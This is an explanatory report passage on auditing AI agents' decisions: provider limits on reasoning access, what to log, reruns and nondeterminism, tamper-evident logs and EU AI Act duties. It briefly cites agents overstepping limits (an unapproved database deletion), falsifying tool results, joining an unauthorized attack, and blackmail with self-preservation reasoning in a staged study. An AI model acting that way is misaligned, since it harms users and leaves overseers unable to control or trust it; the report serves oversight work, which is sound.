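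An incident report for directors should therefore separate what the agent wrote before it acted from what it wrote when asked later, and give the time of each. "The agent panicked" and "the agent wrote, after the deletion, that it had panicked" would lead a board to look for different things. The retailer would be in a worse position than Lemkin or Crane if it questioned its refund agent six weeks after the refusal. If the provider had replaced the model by then, the explanation would come from a model that had never handled the ticket.

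## Model providers' interfaces: what a customer can record and rerun

The retailer can't learn much from an explanation its agent writes six weeks after refusing the refund, so it would want the reasoning the agent wrote at the time. The retailer rents its model through an API, which lets its software send text to the model and receive the reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for the written reasoning behind a reply, but none sends the customer the original text.

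### What the three providers return

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classified 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including the monitoring of written reasoning, and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them. A mechanism can get that rating if at least one major provider runs the technology, even if customers can't use it. The details also change quickly. OpenAI has added new restrictions with GPT-6.2 since the paper was dated, on 10 September.

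The table compares OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. The first two were current in late November 2026. Google's dates from June and covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, so newer models may differ.

| What the customer can get | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | No | No | No |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models, by default for many older ones | On request, but sometimes empty |
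| Encrypted reasoning | Yes, when OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | Yes | Yes |

The retailer's software can send the encrypted block back so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning, but only the provider can read the block.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Many newer Claude models return a summary only if the customer asks for it. A retailer that moved its agent from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing this setting could stop receiving summaries without seeing an error message.

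In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna says he opened the session logs that Claude Code had saved on his computer and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning. He says full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. Anthropic now says that no display setting returns full reasoning. That doesn't rule out access through a private contract, so a large customer should ask.

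A customer who requests a reasoning summary may not get one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf calls missing summaries "known and expected" for the older o3 models, particularly when a request includes tools, which agents nearly always use. OpenAI had improved its summaries for GPT-5 by the time of that reply, but Google still warns that a simple request, such as comparing 33 days with 30, may produce no summary.

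### A summary that the board can't check

OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, begins "I’m looking at a straightforward question". Google's sample summary, for an algebra problem, includes "My gut tells me to try factoring". A director could easily mistake either for the model's own words. Google Cloud's *Thinking* adds to the confusion because it describes what Agent Studio users see as the "full thinking process" in one place and as summaries in another.

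Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise the reasoning. It says the summaries keep the key ideas, but the customer can't check this. If the summary of the refund run didn't mention the manager, the retailer couldn't tell whether the agent never thought of one or the summariser left it out. OpenAI and Google do report how many tokens of reasoning the model produced. If the agent used 900 tokens and the summary has 60, the retailer knows that a lot is missing but can't tell what it was.

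The retailer could partly test the summaries by running invented tickets on which the agent does consult a manager, then counting how many summaries mention the consultation. This would reveal a summariser that drops even the options an agent acts on, but not one that drops only the options an agent rejects, and the director is asking about rejected options.

The agent could instead put its reasoning in its reply, but on several recent Claude models Anthropic may refuse requests that try to draw out internal reasoning this way. The essay on audit logs proposed only a short record of the decision, the rule and the rejected options. Anthropic may well allow that, but the retailer should test it before relying on it.

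### Why providers withhold the original

OpenAI has given three reasons for its restrictions. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which OpenAI wrote for o3 and o4-mini, says the company shows reasoning only in summarised form for safety. OpenAI's current documentation describes limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The company also cited its intellectual property when it limited how many of the agents' words METR and Redwood could publish. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Google's documentation gives no reason.

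In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for companies that run its open models, OpenAI tells them not to show raw reasoning to end users. It gives this advice because the reasoning may contain harmful material or reveal things the company didn't mean to disclose, such as rules in the agent's instructions.

These are good reasons to keep the raw reasoning from the person who wanted £640 back, but much weaker reasons to keep it from the retailer's auditor, who could read it under a confidentiality agreement. Copying is a serious concern when a customer can collect reasoning from thousands of runs, but the reasoning from one disputed refund would be of little use for training a rival model. A provider could release the reasoning for a single disputed run and still refuse bulk access.

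The retailer may already hold that reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's servers decrypt the block whenever a customer sends it back, so Anthropic could presumably decrypt one for an investigator too. But providers offer these blocks for continuing conversations, so the retailer would need a contract that obliges its provider to decrypt one in a dispute. Saving the blocks is cheap and would let the retailer submit them for decryption later.

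### What openly released models change

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can read and store all of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, provide it for analysis and safety research. The company can also keep the exact model for as long as it likes and give an outside expert an identical copy. Reading the original reasoning avoids the summariser's errors, but as the hint experiments showed, that reasoning may not faithfully explain why the model acted as it did.

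In return, the company takes on work the provider would otherwise do. It has to run the hardware and protect text that may contain customers' details. It must also filter that text carefully, because a gpt-oss model can call tools in the middle of its reasoning. Software that deleted the reasoning from the logs to save space could also delete the record of some of the agent's actions. The company may also have to accept a less capable model.

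### What to save

To reconstruct the refund decision, an investigator needs everything the model could read when it made the decision, and everything that affected how it ran:

- the exact model version, including the date or number of the release;
- the instructions, including the descriptions of the tools the agent could use;
- the retrieved documents as the agent received them, because a link to the refund policy may lead to a newer policy six weeks later;
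- every tool result, such as the order record and the courier's dates;
- the settings, such as how much reasoning effort the retailer requested;
- any memory carried over from earlier sessions, and any encrypted reasoning;
- the agent's context before and after each time it was shortened.

The last item is easy to overlook. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. During a long run, the agent's software may condense older material to make room, which developers call compaction. Suppose the customer explained the courier's delay early in a long conversation, and the condensed version kept only the fact that the desk came back late. An auditor who read the full transcript would see the explanation and conclude that the agent had ignored it, even though the agent no longer had it.

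The provider can also change the input before it reaches the model. OpenAI's API leaves out earlier reasoning if, for instance, the customer switches to another model family partway through. Anthropic removes the reasoning from earlier turns with some older Claude models. A saved copy of what the retailer sent can therefore include material the model never received. OpenAI reports such removals in a separate field of its response, which the retailer should save too.

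OpenAI lets a customer change the reasoning effort during a conversation, but the response continues to report the original level. If the retailer's log copies that field, it will be wrong for every step after the change. A customer who sees only a model's name in a response also can't check which model is running, and Ansari lists lying about this among the threats an oversight system has to consider.

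The records take little storage. If each run takes about 200 kilobytes of text, 100,000 tickets a month come to 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a larger obstacle, because the files contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The retailer needs to decide who may open them and when to delete them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Many companies will leave these choices to their logging software. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for such software, so a company can switch logging products without rebuilding its records. Its conventions for generative AI define a timed entry, called a span, for each run of an agent, each call to a model and each use of a tool. Spans are nested, so an investigator can see which model call led to which tool use.

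In the late 2025 versions of the conventions, an entry for a model call had to give the type of operation, the provider and, if the software knew it, the requested model. The conventions recommended also recording the model that answered and the number of tokens. The instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the inputs and results of tools were opt-in. Software was supposed to leave them out unless the company chose to record them, because this content can be very large and often includes personal data.

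The retailer could therefore follow the conventions fully and still have no record of what an order said, only that its agent looked it up at 10:21 and took a third of a second. That is enough to find out why an agent is slow. To find out what information the agent had when it refused a refund, the retailer would need to have turned on the optional content beforehand. Even then, the log could include only the reasoning the provider returned. OpenTelemetry still marked these conventions as under development in late 2025, so some details may have changed.

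### Why a rerun may not give the same answer

With a complete record, the retailer could give the model the same input again and see whether it still refuses. But a language model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same input ought to produce the same text.

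In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

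The differences between reruns begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a program can calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model adds up a huge number of values for every token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Each token affects the ones after it, so the texts then diverge.

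The variation comes mainly from changes in how many requests a server processes together. The server groups requests from many customers into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. The retailer's refund decision could therefore in principle depend on how busy the provider was at that moment. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that explanation mostly wrong, since repeating the same multiplication on one chip gives exactly the same result every time.

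The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the researchers hadn't put much work into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running open models, builds on the method.

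If the original run had used the remedy at temperature zero, an outside investigator could feed the saved material into the same model and compare the results. A word-for-word match would be strong evidence that the record was complete. The investigator would also need the same hardware and software, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different chip or software version can change the numbers.

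A customer who rents a model can't install the remedy and may not be able to set the temperature. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default value. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values can make the model repeat itself or perform worse. The retailer should expect reruns with these models to vary.

Once the provider retires a model, the retailer can't rerun it. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and told customers to move to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If an agent on the old model had refused the refund on 1 February, a complaint made six weeks later, on 15 March, would have come six days after the shutdown. The retailer could still put the case to the newer model, but that would only show how the newer model handles it. A company that knows a shutdown date should rerun its open disputes before then.

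### Counting what happens in 200 reruns

Variation is less of a problem if the retailer repeats the decision many times and counts the outcomes. Suppose it saved everything up to the moment after the agent read the refund policy. It sends this material to the same model 200 times, using simulated tools so that no messages reach a real manager or customer. In 30 of the reruns, the agent asks a manager. The estimated chance of asking is 30/200, or 15%, and the 95% margin of error is

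1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.05.

The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. The retailer would need four times as many reruns to halve the margin of error. The reruns also show that asking a manager was a real option for the agent, though it usually didn't take it. This partly answers the director's question about alternatives, which the hint experiments could not.

The retailer can also change one fact and rerun the decision. Suppose it edits the courier's record to show a prompt collection, and the agent now asks a manager in only 10 of 200 reruns. The rate has dropped by 10 percentage points, give or take about 6, so the delay probably makes the agent more likely to ask.

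Providers' safeguards make this comparison harder. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI discards saved reasoning that comes after an edited tool result. With Anthropic's newer models, the API also checks for such edits and may reject the request. If the edited reruns lost the agent's earlier reasoning and the unedited ones kept it, the two groups would differ in more than the courier's record. The retailer could avoid this by removing the earlier reasoning from both groups.

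An outside auditor would also have to work inside the retailer's account. OpenAI discards reasoning from another organisation, and encrypted reasoning from some of the newest Claude models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. So the auditor would depend on access that the retailer could withdraw.

Open models allow more precise experiments, because researchers can restart one from any sentence of its written reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, resampling individual sentences and measuring how the outcomes changed. In a staged scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed, although a reader would naturally have taken them for the motive. When the researchers removed an important planning sentence, the model often wrote something similar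 later, so a single deletion could make the sentence look less important than it was. The retailer can't restart a rented Claude model from a chosen sentence, because recent versions don't let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply.

However carefully the retailer runs these tests, they measure only how the agent tends to behave, and the original refusal was a single event. In the 170 reruns where the agent also didn't ask a manager, it may have done so for different reasons. Some reruns might have depended on the 30-day limit and others on the customer's tone, and the count doesn't show which of them the original resembled. The edited reruns have the same limitation.

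Directors can still act on the 15%. If 100 customers had the same desk, the same courier and the same five-day delay, about 15 would reach a manager, and chance alone would decide which ones. The retailer could stop leaving this to chance by requiring the agent to ask a manager whenever a courier caused the delay, even without finding out why it refused this refund.

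## The Agent Flight Recorder: what a tamper-evident log proves

The retailer could save everything needed to rerun the refund decision and still not convince the customer's lawyer, because it could have edited the records before handing them over. A tamper-evident log would let the lawyer check whether it had. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a log of this kind for agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They acknowledge that its cryptography is standard. The newer parts are the choice of what to record about each action and the tests of the whole system.

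### Eight fields for each action

The recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls and writes an entry with eight fields for each one.

| Field | What it stores | The refusal of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs the model proposed | Send this refusal to this customer |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Whatever check the retailer applies to outgoing messages |
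| Human approval | Who approved, what they were shown and when | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The message as sent |
| Effects | The result, change or error | The email system accepted the message |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, with their hashes, and whether it was working on a test or live system | The order and refund policy, on the live system |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent's software and tools | The release in use that day |
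| Delegation provenance | Which other agent requested the action, and with what authority | None |

The Replit database deletion was one of the cases that motivated the design. A complete log entry would have shown the command, the live system it ran on and the lack of approval, without anyone having to ask the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that each approval carry a signature linking a named person to that specific action.

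The code field doesn't mention the version of the language model, so a retailer that rents its model should add it.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The recorder uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has a file and an earlier copy of its hash can check whether the file has changed.

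In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and eᵢ is entry number i, then

prev(eᵢ) = H(eᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the refund log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order: delivered 33 days ago | 0000 | 7c1e |
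| 2 | Read policy: 30 days, but a manager may grant exceptions | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Sent refusal | b94a | 2f60 |

After the complaint, somebody at the retailer deletes the words about the manager from entry 2. The hash of entry 2 changes from b94a to, say, e815. Entry 3 still contains b94a, so anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 will find the mismatch.

A more careful person would also write e815 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's own hash, but there is no fourth entry to reveal the change. In a longer log, they would have to recalculate every later entry, which would take about half a second for 10,000 entries at the recorder's measured speed.

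A hash chain that never leaves the company therefore catches only careless tampering. But if the lawyer had received the hash 2f60 before the complaint, the rewritten log would produce a different hash, and the lawyer could see that the log had been changed. The chain reveals careful tampering only if someone outside the company receives a hash before anyone has a reason to alter the log.

### Proving that one event belongs to a batch of 100

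To check the refusal against a hash published 50 entries later, the lawyer would need all the entries in between, which concern other customers. A Merkle tree would let the lawyer check the refusal without seeing those entries.

The recorder collects 100 events into a batch and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, called the Merkle root, is left. It reuses the last event's hash where needed to complete the pairs. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a batch of 100 takes seven rounds.

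To prove that the refusal was in the batch, the retailer gives the lawyer the refusal's record and seven hashes, one for each round. The lawyer hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the seven hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the remaining six. If the seventh round produces the Merkle root, the record was in the batch. The seven hashes take up 7 × 32 = 224 bytes and reveal nothing readable about the other 99 events. A batch of a million events would need only 20 hashes.

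The recorder then links each batch to the one before. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the value it publishes is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. The first batch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier value. The lawyer therefore has one last step, which is to join the Merkle root to the previous batch's published value and hash the two together. If the retailer dropped a whole batch, the next one would refer to a value that matched nothing in its log.

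### Publishing the value outside the company

The recorder sends each Rₜ to a public blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep, so that no single company can rewrite it. The blockchain stores Rₜ, a link to the previous value, the batch number, the time and the sender's address, but nothing about the refund.

The retailer stores each event's contents separately, encrypted with their own key, so it can give the lawyer the key to the refusal without exposing other customers. Because the published value doesn't include those contents, it can't restore them if the retailer loses its files, though it would still show that a log existed.

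Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They made 100 test transactions on a practice network, measured the computing used, and converted it at assumed prices. If the retailer's agent handled 100,000 tickets a month with four actions each, the retailer would pay about $9 a month on the cheaper network.

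At that rate a batch would fill in about 11 minutes on average. Until the recorder publishes the batch, anyone who controls the recorder could rewrite those entries unnoticed. Smaller batches shorten this period but cost more to publish. A company could also delay publication on purpose, so someone outside the company has to check that the values arrive on time.

The published values also don't identify the company, so an outsider has to know which blockchain address belongs to the retailer's recorder. The retailer announces the address itself, for example in a signed notice. If it didn't do so in advance, it could publish two different histories from two addresses and later show the lawyer whichever it preferred.

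### Cheaper ways to fix a record in time

A company can put a hash beyond its own control without using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare their method with several older ones, though they didn't build and test the alternatives.

| Method | How it works | Whom an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage refuses changes and deletions for a set period | Whoever runs and configures the storage |
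| Timestamping authority | An outside body signs a statement that it received a given hash at a given time | That body |
| Transparency log | A third party adds the hash to a list designed so that outsiders can detect any rewriting | The operator of the list |
| Public blockchain | Many independent computers keep the value | The network, and the company's notice of its address |

The Agent Flight Recorder describes a hash chain with write-once storage as enough for an internal audit. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, it says a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. It argues that a blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party.

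This advantage seems narrow. The customer with the desk never agreed on a timestamping authority either, but might well accept a signed time from one unconnected to the retailer. The case for a blockchain is stronger between companies in different countries that distrust each other's institutions.

For the retailer, one timestamp a day would provide most of the benefit. The latest hash depends on every earlier entry, so timestamping it would make later changes to any of them detectable. The retailer could even email the hash to its outside auditor every evening. It could still rewrite a morning entry undetected until the email went out, but the customer complained six weeks after the refusal, and by then any change to that day's entries would have been detectable.

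### What the tests measured

The researchers ran most of their tests on invented agent activity of up to 10,000 events, with a mix of tool types based on public documentation. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging in the same test. It therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the researchers describe the totals as what it adds. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was preparing a batch for publication, which it could do in the background. These delays would not be noticeable next to a model that takes seconds to reply.

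They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, and the overhead was even smaller. The real runs included no approvals or delegations, so the fields that matter most for showing whom the agent asked were not tested on real data.

To test tamper detection, the researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. In a fork, the company keeps two versions of the history and shows each to different people.

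| Tampering detected | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later entry exists to reveal a change. There were no false alarms. These percentages follow from the mathematics, and the test mostly confirms that the code works, so they aren't comparable to a monitor's detection rate.

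The last row is the most important. Someone who alters an entry and recalculates everything after it effectively creates a fork, and the system caught none of those without publication. The 100% for edits in the middle column therefore applies only when the tamperer didn't recalculate the later entries.

In another test, the researchers planted failures in invented logs and compared searches by field with a plain text search. They measured precision, the share of search results that are relevant. A text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, a precision of 0.013. A text search for a delegated action returned 13 entries, of which one was relevant, a precision of 0.077. Searches by field had a precision of 1.0 in both cases.

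The improvement comes from the fields, not the cryptography. The version with fields but no hashes scored just as well, so a company could get this benefit from an ordinary database. The comparison also favors the recorder, because the field search looked for one rule by name while the text search looked for general words such as "guardrail". If the plain log included the rule's name, searching for it might have worked nearly as well.

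The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches. They acknowledge that nobody has yet used the recorder to investigate a real incident, and that they compared it with ordinary logging, which is easier to beat than a mature audit system. The tests therefore don't show how well the fields would help an investigator who doesn't know in advance what went wrong.

### Should the log include written reasoning?

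Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

The variation matters less than they suggest, because a hash works on any text that stays fixed after the model has written it. Privacy is a concern, but it applies equally to order records and customers' messages, which the recorder already encrypts. Contracts are a bigger obstacle, and the major providers don't give customers the original reasoning. Even so, the retailer could seal the encrypted reasoning it does receive. If the provider later agreed to decrypt it for a dispute, the published value would show that the retailer hadn't substituted a different block after the complaint.

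The argument for keeping the reasoning is that it can show things the eight fields miss. For the refund, all eight could be complete and accurate without showing that the agent had thought of asking a manager. After the Hugging Face breach, the agents' reasoning was also the best evidence that many of them knew the attack was unauthorized.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, also want the log to include reasons, but people's reasons rather than the model's. Their log covers a model's life from the choice of training data to incidents after launch. Whenever somebody approves a release, waives a safety rule or vouches for a dataset, the log records who did it, why, and under what conditions. For the model's own activity, they prefer metadata such as times and versions to raw text.

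Their example is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved them, but that information is often scattered across emails and software systems. In the refund case, a tamper-evident log would show who let the agent refuse customers without asking a manager, and why. A board may find that more useful than the agent's reasoning, because directors can question the person who gave the approval.

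*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard for agents' logs, allows the entry for a decision to include a hash of the reasoning but never the text, which a company may keep in a separate system with tighter access. This is sensible if the company does keep the text, since the hash is useless without it. An entry can also give the number of alternatives the agent considered. In one example, an agent approves a £500 payment and the entry records that it considered two alternatives, without naming them. A director who asked what else the refund agent had considered would learn little from such a count.

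### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the recorder sealed them. It is complete if every relevant event reached the recorder, and true if each entry was correct when the recorder wrote it. A seal with a published value gives good evidence of integrity, but almost none of completeness or truth.

A shop's numbered receipt book works in much the same way. If somebody tears out receipt 212, the gap is obvious, but a sale that nobody wrote down leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their goals. If an agent reaches a tool by a route the recorder doesn't cover, or the retailer drops an event before it enters the chain, the remaining entries still match.

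The Agent Flight Recorder paper suggests running the recorder in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the retailer hadn't modified the recorder. The retailer would still have to show that the agent had no other way to reach its tools.

An entry can also be false from the start, like the tool results that some OpenAI agents falsified in July. Once an attacker controls the machine, nobody can rely on what it writes next. Publication still helps because it shows which entries existed before the break-in.

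Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show why the agent acted. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails give the order of events, "not causal explanation". If the log included a hash of the refund agent's reasoning, the retailer could prove that the passage about the 30-day limit existed on the day of the refusal and that nobody had made it up after the complaint. Replit's customer and PocketOS's founder couldn't prove as much about the explanations their agents gave them. But the hint experiments found that models often leave out what changed their answer, and a hash can't reveal what was left out, so a company that told its board it had "verified reasoning" would be claiming too much.

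### Recording before the action, and by somebody else

Sharif's draft includes two rules that would make an agent's log more complete and reliable. The first sets when the recorder writes an entry. A log written only after each action can't show that a safety check took place beforehand. If a policy blocks a decision or the agent passes it to a person, the recorder must write that down before anything else happens. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the recorder must also write one entry before the agent moves money, delegates work or changes anything in another system, and a second with the result. If such an agent deleted a database and then crashed the recorder, the log would still contain the entry written before the deletion.

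The rule might not cover the desk. No policy blocked the agent, which decided to refuse and then did so. The recorder could therefore write the entry after the refusal, unless the law classed the agent as high-risk.

The recorder labels each entry as written before or after the action, but a dishonest company could mislabel it. For the most secure systems, the draft recommends a signed timestamp from an outside authority, which would add an estimated 50 to 200 milliseconds per request. The timestamp would prove that the entry existed by a certain time. To show that the entry came before the refusal, the lawyer would also need an independent time for the refusal, such as the one in the customer's inbox.

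The second rule concerns who writes the log. In less secure systems, an agent may record itself if this is noted in the log. At the middle security level and above, the draft recommends a separate program with its own signing key, such as a gateway that every request must pass through. Sharif rightly argues that such a program has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but the retailer, which would probably run both the gateway and the agent, does have one.

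The draft partly deals with this by recommending that a different party, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, keep an unchangeable copy of the log, and that somebody regularly compare it with the working copy. Only the auditor would reassure the customer's lawyer, since a compliance team works for the retailer.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) instead proposes that every party keep its own records, linked by a shared identifier. In its example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. With linked records from all three agents, an investigator could find where the request went wrong.

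Comparing the log with other systems' records is also the most practical check on completeness. If the retailer's email system holds a message from the agent to a manager and the agent's log doesn't, the log is incomplete, even if its hashes match. The comparison is more convincing when an outsider holds the other record, as Hugging Face did in July.

None of these proposals is a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, lets individuals post drafts without endorsing them. The latest version of Sharif's draft found for this report is the second, dated 19 August 2026. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. The first version, from March, lacked both rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise that version for having no evaluation and no link to a public blockchain. The second version adds the optional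 outside timestamps but still reports no test of how well the format works in an investigation.

In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to set up a working group on auditing agents (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined on 6 July, according to the proposal page. A company that adopts Sharif's format now would be relying on one person's proposal, which may change. But the rules on timing and independence don't depend on the format, so the retailer could apply both to the log it already has.

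## The EU AI Act and court rules: which records must be kept and which count as evidence

A sealed log can show that nobody changed the refund records after the complaint. The law determines whether the retailer had to keep those records and whether a court would consider them. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to log what their AI systems do, but it doesn't require them to keep the systems' written reasoning. An American federal court might well admit that reasoning as evidence, though a jury would be free to doubt that it explains the decision.

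### What companies must log under the AI Act

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants almost certainly would be. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

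The AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses one. A retailer that built its own hiring agent on a rented model would be both.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it |
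|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Provider |
| 14 | People can monitor, override and stop the system while it runs | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Deployer |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider |

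Under Article 12, the log must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The law specifies the contents of log entries for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera with a database. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*).

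*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems share the work, the usual log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. The law's general aim of traceability gives this argument some support. But only the biometric rule explicitly requires records to identify human reviewers, so other companies could reasonably conclude that they may leave reviewers out. A board that wants to know whom its agent asked should request more records than the law requires.

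Article 14 comes closest in the Act to requiring live observability. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A company could meet these requirements with a good dashboard and trained staff, without showing anyone the model's reasoning.

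None of the five articles requires written reasoning. Article 13 does require the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. A company could presumably give that explanation by setting out the main factors in the decision, without producing a transcript.

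The Act might still help a company get more information from its model's supplier. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A retailer with a hiring agent could use those negotiations to ask the supplier to decrypt disputed reasoning. The supplier could reply that the retailer doesn't need it to comply, because Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning.

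The Act's minimum of six months of logs would cover a complaint made after six weeks. But English law generally gives a customer six years to sue for breach of contract, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may no longer have the records it needs to defend itself.

### Postponed dates and a missing standard

The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often replace an agent's model with a newer one, and it isn't obvious whether that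 would count as a significant change.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to request the standards it needs "without undue delay". The adopted text of Article 12 does not require logs to conform to recognised standards, although Sharif wrote that it does in the March version of his proposed log format. A company can therefore comply without a standard, but it has to judge for itself which events to record.

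Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* lists its start date as 2 August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider generally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. A hiring agent rejecting applicants because of their race could qualify as a serious incident, but one wrongly refused refund would not.

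However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which defines them. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* nonetheless lists the reporting duty as in force since August 2026, even for some Annex I products, so a cautious company would report.

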